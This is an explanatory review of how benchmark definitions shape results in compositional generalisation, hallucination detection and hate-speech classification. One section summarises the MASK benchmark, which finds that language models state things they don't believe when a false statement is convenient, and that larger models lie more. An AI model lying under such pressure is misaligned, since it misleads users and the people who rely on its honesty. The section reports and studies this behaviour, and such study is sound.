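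Kim and Linzen deliberately combined all the cases in one generalisation set. A model that solved every lexical case and no structural one would score 85.7 per cent (18/21). *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates, so a reader who shares that view could see this score as a near-total failure on the cases that matter.

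Others think the structural cases are too demanding. Moisio and colleagues describe an argument by Atticus Geiger and colleagues that a test is fair only if the training data shows how each rule applies to each kind of input. By that standard, a model that has seen modified phrases only as objects can't be expected to interpret them as subjects. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure new to them. The two sides disagree about what the ability is, and better test items wouldn't resolve that.

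COGS also has flaws that both sides could agree to fix. The deeper-nesting cases need variable names that never occur in training, so they are practically impossible for models trained only on COGS. *ReCOGS* (2023) traces other failures to incidental details of the formulas. Moisio and colleagues report that one set of ReCOGS changes, which added filler words like "um" and moved phrases to the front of the sentence, raised a Transformer's accuracy on modified subjects from 0 to 20.5 per cent.

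Moisio and colleagues improved accuracy much more by adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, such as "a big dog" and "a mouse that walked". With their version of the formulas, accuracy on the modified subjects rose from 1.7 to 73.3 per cent, and to 92.4 per cent with two artificial constructions. The tested construction still never appeared as a subject in training. They conclude that structural generalisation isn't inherently harder for Transformers than lexical generalisation. Someone who thinks the ability includes learning from sparse data could still count the original failure as genuine.

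### Comparing rankings with Kendall's tau

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, asked whether all these splits at least rank models alike. They measured this with concurrence, the correlation between models' scores on two splits. (Researchers have used the same idea to compare dozens of benchmarks at once.) As their correlation they used Kendall's tau, which considers every pair of models. A pair is concordant if the same model is ahead on both splits, and discordant if the order reverses. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ models,

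$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Six models make 15 pairs, so $\tau$ is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73 if two pairs are discordant and (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60 if three are.

Sun and colleagues compared six models: two LSTMs (an older kind of neural network), a Transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained models T5 and BART, and Neural-BTG, which has a built-in grammar. These are the models' average accuracies, in per cent, on the length splits of GeoQuery and Spider, two datasets of human-written questions paired with database queries.

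| Model | GeoQuery | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 41.1 | 35.4 |
| BART | 36.1 | 7.4 |
| Transformer | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| Neural-BTG | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| One-directional LSTM | 18.5 | 12.7 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 16.2 | 14.0 |

BART is second on GeoQuery and last on Spider, which makes four pairs discordant. The two LSTMs also swap places, which makes a fifth, and one pair is tied on Spider. The other nine of the 15 pairs are concordant, so $\tau$ is (9 − 5)/15 = 0.27. Sun and colleagues report 0.23 for these two splits, probably because they compared individual training runs instead of averages. Without BART, $\tau$ would be 0.70, so with six models, one model can change whether two benchmarks seem to agree.

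### Eighteen splits that rarely agree

Sun and colleagues compared 18 splits of four datasets (SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider). The average concurrence was 0.22, which corresponds to two rankings disagreeing on the order of about six pairs out of 15. Two random rankings would disagree on seven or eight.

Some of the disagreement is noise from training. Neural networks start from random weights, and on these tasks the same model can score very differently from one run to the next. Sun and colleagues estimated this noise by comparing each split with itself across runs, and found an average self-concurrence of 0.76. They therefore set the threshold for high concurrence at 0.7, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits passed it. Noise lowers the 0.22 somewhat but can't explain most of the gap.

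Five of those ten pairs include an ordinary random split. For example, the random split of GeoQuery ranks the models much as the template split of Spider does, with a concurrence of 0.84. A test of compositional generalisation has doubtful discriminant validity if it ranks models like a test that doesn't require that ability.

High concurrence can also mean little. SCAN's template split has a concurrence of 0.76 with Spider's random split, but T5 scores 34.3 per cent on the template split and every other model scores between 0.0 and 1.1. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of thirty. Sun and colleagues found that average accuracy doesn't predict concurrence. This rules out a general effect of difficulty, but it doesn't make rankings of near-zero scores informative.

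Splits of the two human-written datasets agreed most with one another, averaging 0.54, which is still well below the threshold. Splits of the synthetic datasets averaged 0.22 among themselves, and mixed pairs averaged 0.19.

### Shared data against shared definitions

If different definitions caused the low concurrence, splits of the same type should agree across datasets. Sun and colleagues found an average concurrence of 0.32 for pairs with the same type of split but different data, and 0.38 for pairs with the same data but different types of split. They conclude that the data matters more than the definition, but a difference of 0.06 is small for six models with this much noise. Pairs that shared neither had lower values than both groups, so the definition does seem to matter somewhat.

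For the length splits alone, the average was 0.16, and those that involved SCAN were close to zero. But these splits define length differently. Lake and Baroni divided SCAN by the number of actions in the answer, as did Sun and colleagues. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) describes Spider's length split, which sorts items by the length of the question. On SCAN the two measures can differ widely, since "jump around left thrice" has four words but takes 24 actions. So some of the disagreement between splits that seem to share a definition may come from different definitions of length.

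"The same data" covers several things too, including the task, the vocabulary and the output format. To separate the effect of the task, Sun and colleagues added NACS, a dataset from *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that reverses SCAN, so the model turns actions back into commands. Concurrence was lower between NACS and SCAN than between NACS and the other datasets, except on the length splits, where it was 0.73.

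A change in scoring rule can move a model from the bottom of a ranking to the top. T5 scored zero on the whole COGS benchmark under strict exact match because it spaces its output differently from the reference answers. When Sun and colleagues ignored harmless spacing differences, it scored 82.9 per cent on the generalisation set, the highest of the six models. They made this correction before computing concurrence, so spacing doesn't explain their results, but anyone comparing published scores needs to know which rule produced them.

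Vegner and colleagues cite the conflicting rankings as evidence that models succeed through memorisation or task-specific tricks. Rankings can't show this, because two models with different but real compositional skills would also change places when the test changed.

### Replacing familiar words with made-up ones

SCAN's new-primitive split assumes that a model has seen "jump" only on its own. T5 saw the word in many sentences during pretraining, which may be why it scores 95.0 per cent on that split while no other model exceeds 0.4 per cent. This exposure makes the measurement flawed, because the combinations tested are no longer new by the test's own definition.

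Najoung Kim and colleagues had tested for this problem on COGS by replacing key words with meaningless strings. Sun and colleagues extended the experiment to GeoQuery and to a SCAN split that holds out "turn left". The pretrained models did much worse with made-up words, but the models without pretraining didn't. T5's score on the COGS generalisation set fell from 82.9 to about 50. Some of that drop could instead be because pretrained models have to process random strings as sequences of unfamiliar fragments.

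The new words also changed the rankings. Concurrence between the original and altered versions of a split was at most 0.69, and on SCAN it was below 0.3. Sun and colleagues argue that controlling the vocabulary makes results more consistent, and more pairs of splits did exceed 0.7 afterwards. But average concurrence between altered and unaltered splits rose only from 0.25 to 0.26. Among the altered splits, the average fell from 0.49 to 0.41, although it rose from 0.63 to 0.66 with SCAN excluded.

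### Tests with large language models

T5 and BART are small by current standards. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two larger models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), on several of the same benchmarks. They were comparing training methods, but their accuracies (in per cent) also show that the ranking changes.

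| Split | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4 | 73.7 |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2 | 28.2 |
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.4 |
| CFQ, maximum compound divergence | 81.1 | 78.7 |

On GeoQuery, Qwen leads by 23 points when the test items have new templates and trails by 15 when they are longer. The dataset is the same, so the type of split makes a large difference here. The two length splits also give conflicting results, as they did in Sun and colleagues' study. These scores compare only two models, both from 2024, so they don't show what today's strongest models can do.

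Pretraining also makes any train-test split harder to interpret. Fu and Liu could keep test combinations out of the fine-tuning data but not out of the pretraining data. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to limit claims about strong systematicity to models they train themselves. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) instead proposes a measure that doesn't depend on a split.

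Different definitions can also lead to opposite conclusions about training methods. Fu and Liu report that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, improves compositional generalisation. It raised Llama's accuracy on SCAN's length split, for example, from 11.9 to as much as 23.4 per cent. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) defines the ability as solving tasks that require deeper composition, and reports that reinforcement learning does not extend it. After supervised training on depth-one tasks and then reinforcement learning, a model solved at most 1 per cent of depth-two tasks, even with 64 attempts at each.

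The two papers use different tasks and starting points but agree on much of what reinforcement learning does. In Fu and Liu's experiments, it mainly made the first answer more accurate, and models trained without it did about as well when they had many attempts. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* likewise finds that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce. That is better compositional generalisation if the term means getting the first answer right, but not if it means being able to solve a problem at all.

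## What counts as a hallucination

People say a language model hallucinates when it states something made up as fact. Researchers use the word in two main senses. It can mean content that a given source, such as a document or a reference answer, doesn't support, or content that is false. Researchers usually call avoiding the first kind faithfulness and avoiding the second factual correctness (or factuality).

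The first sense comes from tasks like summarisation and translation, where there is always a source to compare the output with, but chatbots often answer without one. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes how later surveys widened the definition to include conflicts with real-world facts, so the same word came to cover both conflicts with a source and conflicts with facts. Benchmark makers typically record both kinds of error with the same yes-or-no label.

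### Two rules and four answers

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two senses as rules for labelling answers to questions. Let $a$ be a model's answer, $R$ the set of reference answers, and $c$ any single factual claim in the answer. $R \models c$ means that the references give enough evidence for claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that they contradict it. The label $y$ is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, and the sign $\iff$ means "exactly when". The two rules are

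$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff R \not\models c \ \text{ for at least one } c \text{ in } a,$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff R \models \neg c, \ \text{ or } c \text{ is checkable and false, for at least one } c \text{ in } a.$$

Under the first rule, a single unsupported claim makes the answer a hallucination. Under the second, a claim counts only if it contradicts the references or gets a specific, checkable detail wrong, such as a name or a date.

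Suppose the question is "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and the reference answer is "Mary Shelley".

| Answer | Support rule ($y_{\text{faith}}$) | Correctness rule ($y_{\text{fact}}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | 0 | 0 |
| Mary Shelley, who published it in 1818 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary Shelley, who published it in 1835 | 1 | 1 |
| Percy Shelley | 1 | 1 |

The rules give different verdicts only on the second answer, which includes a correct date that the reference doesn't contain. This difference matters because chatbots usually add a sentence or two of context instead of answering with just a name.

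The third answer could also get a different label elsewhere. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a benchmark of 827 Arabic questions, classes a response that answers the question but adds fabricated facts as a "partial hallucination" and counts it among the non-hallucinated responses. Under both of Valjakka and colleagues' rules, such a response is a hallucination because one false detail is enough.

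The correctness rule doesn't quite test truth either, because it counts any contradiction of the reference as a hallucination, even when the reference is wrong and the answer is true. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### Seven judges and 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues wanted to know which rule automatic labels follow in practice. They took 300 questions, split roughly equally between TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question, giving 900 answers.

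One annotator labeled all 900 by the correctness rule, starting from the reference and looking up other sources where it wasn't enough. A second annotator labeled 300 of them independently. The two agreed on 271. Valjakka and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two labellers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. For the two annotators, kappa was 0.81.

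Seven language models then labelled the same answers as judges. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that contradicts the reference or isn't supported by it, and ruled out external knowledge. Another used the correctness rule and stated that a detail doesn't contradict the reference just because it is missing from it. The table gives each judge's kappa with the first annotator under the support prompt and under the correctness prompt.

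| Judge | Llama answers | Gemma answers | Mistral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.39 → 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.38 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.48 | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.21 → 0.43 |
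| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 labeled 297 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinations, while the annotator labeled 153. They agreed on 156 answers, so $p_o$ is 0.52. Two labelers with those rates would agree on about 51 percent of answers by chance, so kappa is only 0.02. All 144 disagreements were answers that the annotator had accepted.

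Claude Opus 4.7's labels changed little because they were already close to the annotator's under the support prompt. This isn't clearly a strength, since the prompt limited the judge to the reference, and a judge that accepts the true date 1818 under that instruction is ignoring it or applying it loosely. GPT-5.4 may have followed the prompt more closely, but this study can't establish whether it did, because Valjakka and colleagues have no human labels made by the support rule. They conclude that a judge's capability doesn't determine which criterion it applies, and the contrast between these two models is good evidence for that.

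Llama-3-8B is the exception to the general improvement. Under the correctness prompt, its agreement with the annotator rose on Gemma's answers but fell on its own and on Mistral's, where it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations. It could apply the rule in simple cases, since it had passed a check with six of them, including a right answer with a true addition. It may have failed here because the correctness rule requires more knowledge. A judge can detect that "1818" is missing from the reference by comparing two texts, but accepting 1818 and rejecting 1835 requires knowledge of when the book came out.

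### Ruling out other explanations

The correctness prompt was also longer than the support prompt and came with a decision tree, which might have helped on its own. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote two more prompts, a structured version of the support rule and a terse version of the correctness rule, and ran all four with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers. These are the kappas with the first annotator:

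| Criterion | Terse prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Using a structured format changed only 4 per cent of the labels under the correctness rule, and it lowered agreement under the support rule. Changing the rule altered about a third of the labels and raised kappa by at least 0.3 with either format, so the rule accounts for nearly all of the gain in agreement.

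A second experiment tested whether added detail causes the extra hallucination labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, cut 140 answers that both annotators had accepted down to their core, only by deleting words. Two extractions failed, and in the remaining 138 pairs the average answer shrank from 48 words to 16. With the support prompt, GPT-5-mini labelled 53 per cent of the full answers and 23 per cent of the short ones as hallucinations.

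One answer that changed label was about the river Yarra. The reference was "Melbourne", and the full answer added that Melbourne is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. Additions like this explain more than half of the false alarms. The 23 per cent that remained must have another cause.

The most literal version of the support rule did worst. Valjakka and colleagues used a natural language inference model, with the reference as premise and the answer as hypothesis, and labeled an answer as a hallucination if the model's probability of entailment was below 0.5. Kappa was between 0.03 and 0.05. This method rejected 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted. This may be partly because many references are just a name, which entails hardly any sentence.

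These are errors only if the benchmark is supposed to measure correctness. If it is, they are a flaw in how the benchmark operationalises correctness, which a better prompt can largely fix.

The study is limited because the answers come from three small models and the human standard is one person's labels. More than a quarter of the answers hit a length limit and stop mid-sentence, and the judges did worse on those. GPT-5.4's kappa with the correctness prompt was 0.79 on complete answers and 0.56 on truncated ones. The second annotator's agreement with the first also fell, from 0.83 to 0.75. Long answers are harder to label even when complete, probably because they contain more claims to check.

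### When support is the right target

Valjakka and colleagues don't think correctness is always the better criterion. In summarisation, people usually want the support rule. Someone reading a summary of a report assumes each sentence reflects what the report contains. If the summariser adds a true fact from elsewhere, the reader will attribute it to the report's authors, who may not have known it or may disagree with it.

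The same goes for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and answers from them. A company might use it to answer questions about its own contracts, and an answer that is true of most contracts is no use if it isn't in the contract in question. Users can also check a supported answer against the retrieved text.

A retrieved document is the evidence for an answer. Applying the support rule to an answer key such as "Mary Shelley" treats the key as evidence too, although whoever wrote it kept it short and never meant it to list everything true about *Frankenstein*.

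Bang and colleagues give an example of a true answer that its source does not support. A user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, then asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is factually correct but has still hallucinated, because its answer contradicts the document. FaithEval, an existing benchmark that they recommend, includes many items with false contexts like this one, and models often answer from common knowledge instead.

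Even in summarisation, not every addition is a fault. *Mycelium*, a comparison of hallucination benchmarks (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), describes the labels of FaithBench, a summarisation benchmark that distinguishes "benign" hallucinations from "unwanted" ones. The unwanted ones include additions that are both unsupported and false, so the labels depend on truth as well as support.

### What detector scores mean

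Much of this matters for hallucination detectors, programs that try to predict which answers are hallucinations. Some detectors sample several answers to the same question and measure how much those answers disagree. Others examine the model's internal activity. Neither kind has access to the reference answers, but researchers use them to create the labels that detectors have to predict.

A common method is ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, then computes precision and recall from its length. "Mary Shelley, who published it in 1818" has seven words, two of which match the reference. Precision is 2/7, recall is 2/2, and

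$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{2}{7} \cdot 1}{\frac{2}{7} + 1} = \frac{4}{9} \approx 0.44.$$

The answer with the false date, 1835, gets the same score. "Percy Shelley" shares one of its two words with the reference and scores 0.50, higher than either of those answers.

According to Valjakka and colleagues, one group of detector researchers counted answers scoring above 0.3 as correct, and another counted those scoring 0.5 or higher. With the first threshold, all four answers about *Frankenstein* count as correct. With the second, "Percy Shelley" counts as correct and both answers with dates count as hallucinations. Valjakka and colleagues class this labeling as a form of the support rule, because it depends only on the reference. But the reference doesn't support "Percy Shelley", so both sets of labels are wrong on any definition.

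Valjakka and colleagues also looked for the ROUGE-L thresholds that best matched their human labels. These thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the published ones, and even then kappa was no higher than 0.48. The best threshold depends on answer length, so one that works for short answers can't simply be reused for longer ones.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested one detection method against labels from two sources. For answers of about a sentence, GPT-4 decided whether the answer meant the same as the reference answer. For biographies, GPT-4 split the text into claims, and the researchers marked each one as true or false by hand. The labels therefore measure agreement with a reference for the short answers but factual accuracy for the biographies.

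A published detector score therefore measures how well the detector predicts the labels that a particular rule assigns. If the rule penalises answers for adding true information, a detector that flags every long answer could score well without detecting anything false. Valjakka and colleagues didn't rescore any detectors with better labels, so it is unclear how many published rankings would change.

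### How hallucination benchmarks differ

Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score describes the detector and the benchmark together. They compare benchmarks by where the errors come from, which kinds of error the labels distinguish, and how much text each label covers.

The errors in a benchmark can be natural or induced. In RAGTruth, a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation, annotators marked the mistakes that models made when doing the task normally. PsiloQA withheld the context a model needed, so that it was likely to guess. HaluEval instructed models to write hallucinated responses. A detector might learn to recognise the style of deliberate errors and miss natural ones.

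The labels differ as well. HaluEval uses yes-or-no labels. RAGTruth distinguishes conflicts with the source from "baseless" additions, and evident cases from subtle ones. FActScore labels each claim in a text as supported or unsupported. The true date in the *Frankenstein* answer would be an addition under RAGTruth's scheme, but another scheme might have no separate label for it.

Differences in how much text annotators mark are mostly a matter of measurement. One annotator may mark only "1835" as the error and another "published it in 1835", though they agree on what is false. In Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps each annotator's markings, Belikova and Rykov found that one marking lay inside the other in 22 per cent of the pairs that differed. When one annotator's marking lay strictly inside the combined markings of the others, with the same number of separate pieces, its average score was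 0.03 under exact matching and 0.61 under character overlap.

Their own metric, which gives credit for any marked text that falls inside the reference marking, gave it 1.00. But a detector that marks a single character in each hallucinated passage would also get 1.00, so they recommend reporting an overlap score alongside the metric. In another of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on the annotation unit and metric.

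Bang and colleagues add a third definition, in which a hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. They object to treating false statements as hallucinations. A model whose training data ends in 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. They don't count this as a hallucination because the answer, though out of date, agrees with the training data. They also call TruthfulQA a test of factuality rather than hallucination, because a model that repeats a popular myth has usually learned it from human-written training text.

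They call inconsistency with the input "intrinsic" and inconsistency with the training data "extrinsic". Other authors use these words differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with training data or reality. Valjakka and colleagues follow an older usage, in which an addition is extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, whether or not it's true. The year 1818 is extrinsic only in this older sense.

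Bang and colleagues' definition is hard to apply because outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data. Their benchmark, HalluLens, uses Wikipedia instead because they assume most advanced models have trained on it. In one task, models answer short questions generated from Wikipedia pages, and an answer that differs from the page counts as a hallucination. Under their definition, it shouldn't count if any other training text supports it. The task therefore measures something close to factual correctness as judged by Wikipedia, which they wanted to keep separate from hallucination.

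Another task has questions about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and measures how often a model treats them as real. The table compares four models on these two tasks and on an older leaderboard for summaries, where a trained model checks each summary against its news article. Lower percentages are better. The third column is calculated from the published refusal and accuracy rates.

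| Model | Unsupported summaries | Wrong short answers, of those attempted | Wrong short answers, of all questions | Invented things accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 45.2 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.9 | 26.8 | 11.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 48.4 | 8.2 | 13.2 |

GPT-4o is the best of the four models at summaries and the worst on questions about invented things. The smallest model refused 83 per cent of the short-answer questions, so it has the fewest wrong answers as a share of all questions, but almost half of the answers it did give were wrong. Whether a refusal should improve a hallucination score depends on what the score is for. Bang and colleagues point out that refusing reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, and they report refusals separately.

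Some refusals also have nothing to do with hallucination. The Gemma models refused to discuss any medicines, real or invented, so they scored well on the invented ones.

These models are all from 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. The reversals are still useful evidence that a low hallucination rate in one sense doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. Some later researchers test the senses separately. For example, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses RAGTruth to test consistency with a source, alongside three HalluLens tasks.

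### False answers and lies

A model can also give a false answer that it would reject if asked neutrally. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many honesty tests measure only accuracy, and that developers often present scores on benchmarks like TruthfulQA as evidence of honesty. TruthfulQA has thus been used to test hallucination, factuality and honesty.

Ren and colleagues write $B$ for a model's belief and $S$ for its statement. A model is inaccurate if $B$ is false. It lies if $S \neq B$ and it intends the receiver to believe $S$. In the *Frankenstein* case there are four combinations:

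| Belief | Statement | Accurate? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | Mary Shelley | Yes | No |
| Mary Shelley | Percy Shelley | Yes | Yes |
| Percy Shelley | Percy Shelley | No | No |
| Percy Shelley | Mary Shelley | No | Yes |

The correctness rule gives the second and third rows the same label because the statement is false in both. It does not count the fourth row as a hallucination, because the statement is true even though the model believes it is false.

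MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be convenient, such as drafting a press release. Separately, the model is asked the question three times without pressure, along with two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. If these neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief. Another language model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares these positions. Hand labels for 150 examples matched the automated final result 86 per cent of the time.

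Among ten prominent models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This is strong evidence of discriminant validity, because if the honesty test only measured accuracy, both scores would have risen together. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not hold for newer ones.

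The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasive answers don't lower it. No model that Ren and colleagues plot was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples.

The word "belief" is contested when applied to language models. Ren and colleagues avoid the debate by defining a belief as an answer the model gives consistently when it isn't under pressure. They try to write situations in which a false statement could plausibly deceive someone, but they don't test for intent.

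The honesty benchmark MASK leaves room for disagreement about what a lie is. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists its six kinds of pressure prompt, which include requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and requests to write disinformation. A model that complies may help to deceive the eventual readers, but it hasn't necessarily misled the user, who asked for the falsehood. Someone who thinks a model lies only when it misleads the user would call this harmful compliance and leave it out of an honesty score.

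## What counts as hate speech

Definitions of hallucination differ mostly because researchers have different uses in mind, while definitions of hate speech also differ because people's values and countries' laws do. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (Bäumler, Blöcher et al., 2025) calls hate speech a contested concept. Legal definitions vary by country, platforms often keep theirs vague so they can deal flexibly with unwanted posts, and researchers shape theirs to fit the aims of a study. In Germany, one post can break several criminal laws at once, while some other countries don't criminalise even extreme hate speech.

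The same remark can be legal, break a platform's rules, and be labeled "toxic" in one dataset and "non-toxic" in another. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) point out in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that these judgments can differ without anyone being inconsistent.

### The parts of a definition

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions from research papers, platforms, official documents and two chatbots. Definitions of hate speech and toxicity differ in at least five ways:

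- **Target group.** YouTube's list of protected characteristics includes immigration status and being a veteran. A code of conduct between the European Commission and internet companies covers only race, colour, religion, descent and national or ethnic origin.
- **Intent.** Some definitions include language that the speaker intends to be derogatory. Bäumler and colleagues object that the text alone often doesn't reveal what the speaker intended.
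- **Effect.** Berezin and colleagues define toxicity by the stress a message causes in its audience. An insult in Chinese to someone who can't read Chinese is barely toxic by this standard, however hostile the sender.
- **Severity.** The European code requires incitement to violence or hatred. For John Nockleby, writing in an encyclopedia of the American constitution in 2000, it was enough to disparage someone because of a group characteristic.
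- **Profanity.** Some researchers call any vulgar language toxic, but people also swear to show solidarity, and hate speech needs no swear words.

In 2021, HASOC, a shared task on hate speech, gave "All poor people are stupid" as an example of hate speech. Its definition covers negative claims made about people because they belong to a group, and it lists social status among the relevant characteristics.

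HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that Paul Röttger and colleagues published the same year, defines hate speech more narrowly, as abuse of a protected group. Its protected characteristics include age, disability, race, religion and sex but not poverty or class, so under this definition the message is abusive but not hate speech.

The table shows the results of applying these and two other definitions as written. The last column uses Melis and colleagues' definition of offensive language, which is any content with malevolent intentions towards a group or a person, for whatever reason.

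| Message | HASOC 2021 | HateCheck | European code | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All poor people are stupid" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Women are just so sickening" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You are human garbage" | No | No | No | Yes |

Someone who thinks that contempt for the poor is hate speech would reject even a perfect implementation of HateCheck's definition.

### Toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful

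Researchers also use several words for overlapping things. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) showed this in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* by comparing six English datasets. In the dataset by Thomas Davidson and colleagues, a post can be hateful or offensive but not both. In HatEval, "aggressive" posts are a subset of hateful ones. In TRAC, "aggression" is an umbrella term that includes insincere politeness. In Toxkaggle, a set of Wikipedia comments, the umbrella term is "toxic", and insults, threats and identity hate are subtypes. Fortuna and colleagues found 301 Toxkaggle comments labelled "insult" but not "toxic". This contradicts the dataset's own scheme, so it is a labelling flaw rather than a different definition.

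They then converted each message into a list of numbers based on its words, averaged these lists for each category, and measured the distances between the averages. The "hate speech" in Davidson's dataset was closer to Toxkaggle's "identity hate" than to the "hate speech" in a dataset by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy. TRAC's "aggression" and Toxkaggle's "toxic" were not close, although both are umbrella terms. But these distances also reflect topic and platform, and TRAC's posts come from Facebook.

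In a second experiment, Fortuna and colleagues ran Google's Perspective API, a moderation tool that scores toxicity, on all six datasets. Its F1 for toxicity was higher on Davidson's dataset than on Toxkaggle. They attribute differences like this to definitions, samples or inconsistent annotation. The samples alone could have a large effect, because about 83 per cent of Davidson's posts are hateful or offensive, while only about 10 per cent of Toxkaggle's comments are harmful in any way. Even if the definitions were identical, a classifier that catches 80 per cent of toxic messages and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.88 on Davidson's dataset and 0.60 on Toxkaggle.

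*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta study of toxicity detection in 17 languages, combines toxicity and hate speech datasets because most dataset makers use the two terms almost interchangeably. The researchers expect this to make little difference to their findings. Combining the datasets may be reasonable for comparing translation methods, but the resulting score doesn't measure hate speech under any one definition.

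### Changing the definition in the prompt

Melis and colleagues broke their 20 definitions into 14 elements. Four are foundational: the form of communication, the target, the problematic content, and the group characteristics that motivate the attack. Without the group characteristics, a definition describes offensive language rather than hate speech. The other ten elements add detail or new information, such as a list of characteristics, possible consequences, exceptions, or a statement that hate speech can be implicit.

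They combined these elements into definitions and tested how each definition changed the labels that Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL gave without any examples (zero-shot). Besides HateCheck, they used Learning from the Worst, a collection of deliberately difficult items, and Measuring Hate Speech, which contains real social media posts. Each test used 3,901 items, 68 per cent of them hateful.

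The scores below are macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful items) times 100. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores across all definitions.

| Dataset | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama 3 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 76.0–80.1 |
| HateCheck | Mistral | 78.6 | 75.1 | 73.9–81.7 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 74.4–76.3 |
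| Learning from the Worst | Llama 3 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 71.8–74.2 |
| Learning from the Worst | Mistral | 56.1 | 53.8 | 53.0–62.2 |
| Learning from the Worst | Flan-T5 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 62.3–64.2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama 3 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 69.1–74.7 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral | 79.1 | 77.1 | 75.6–78.2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Flan-T5 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 74.3–75.5 |

Adding a definition changed scores by anywhere from −8.8 to +6.1 points, and whether it helped depended on the model. Flan-T5 always did better with a definition. Llama did worse with every definition on two of the three datasets. It already flagged too many harmless posts without a definition, and adding one made it flag even more, though it also missed less hate speech.

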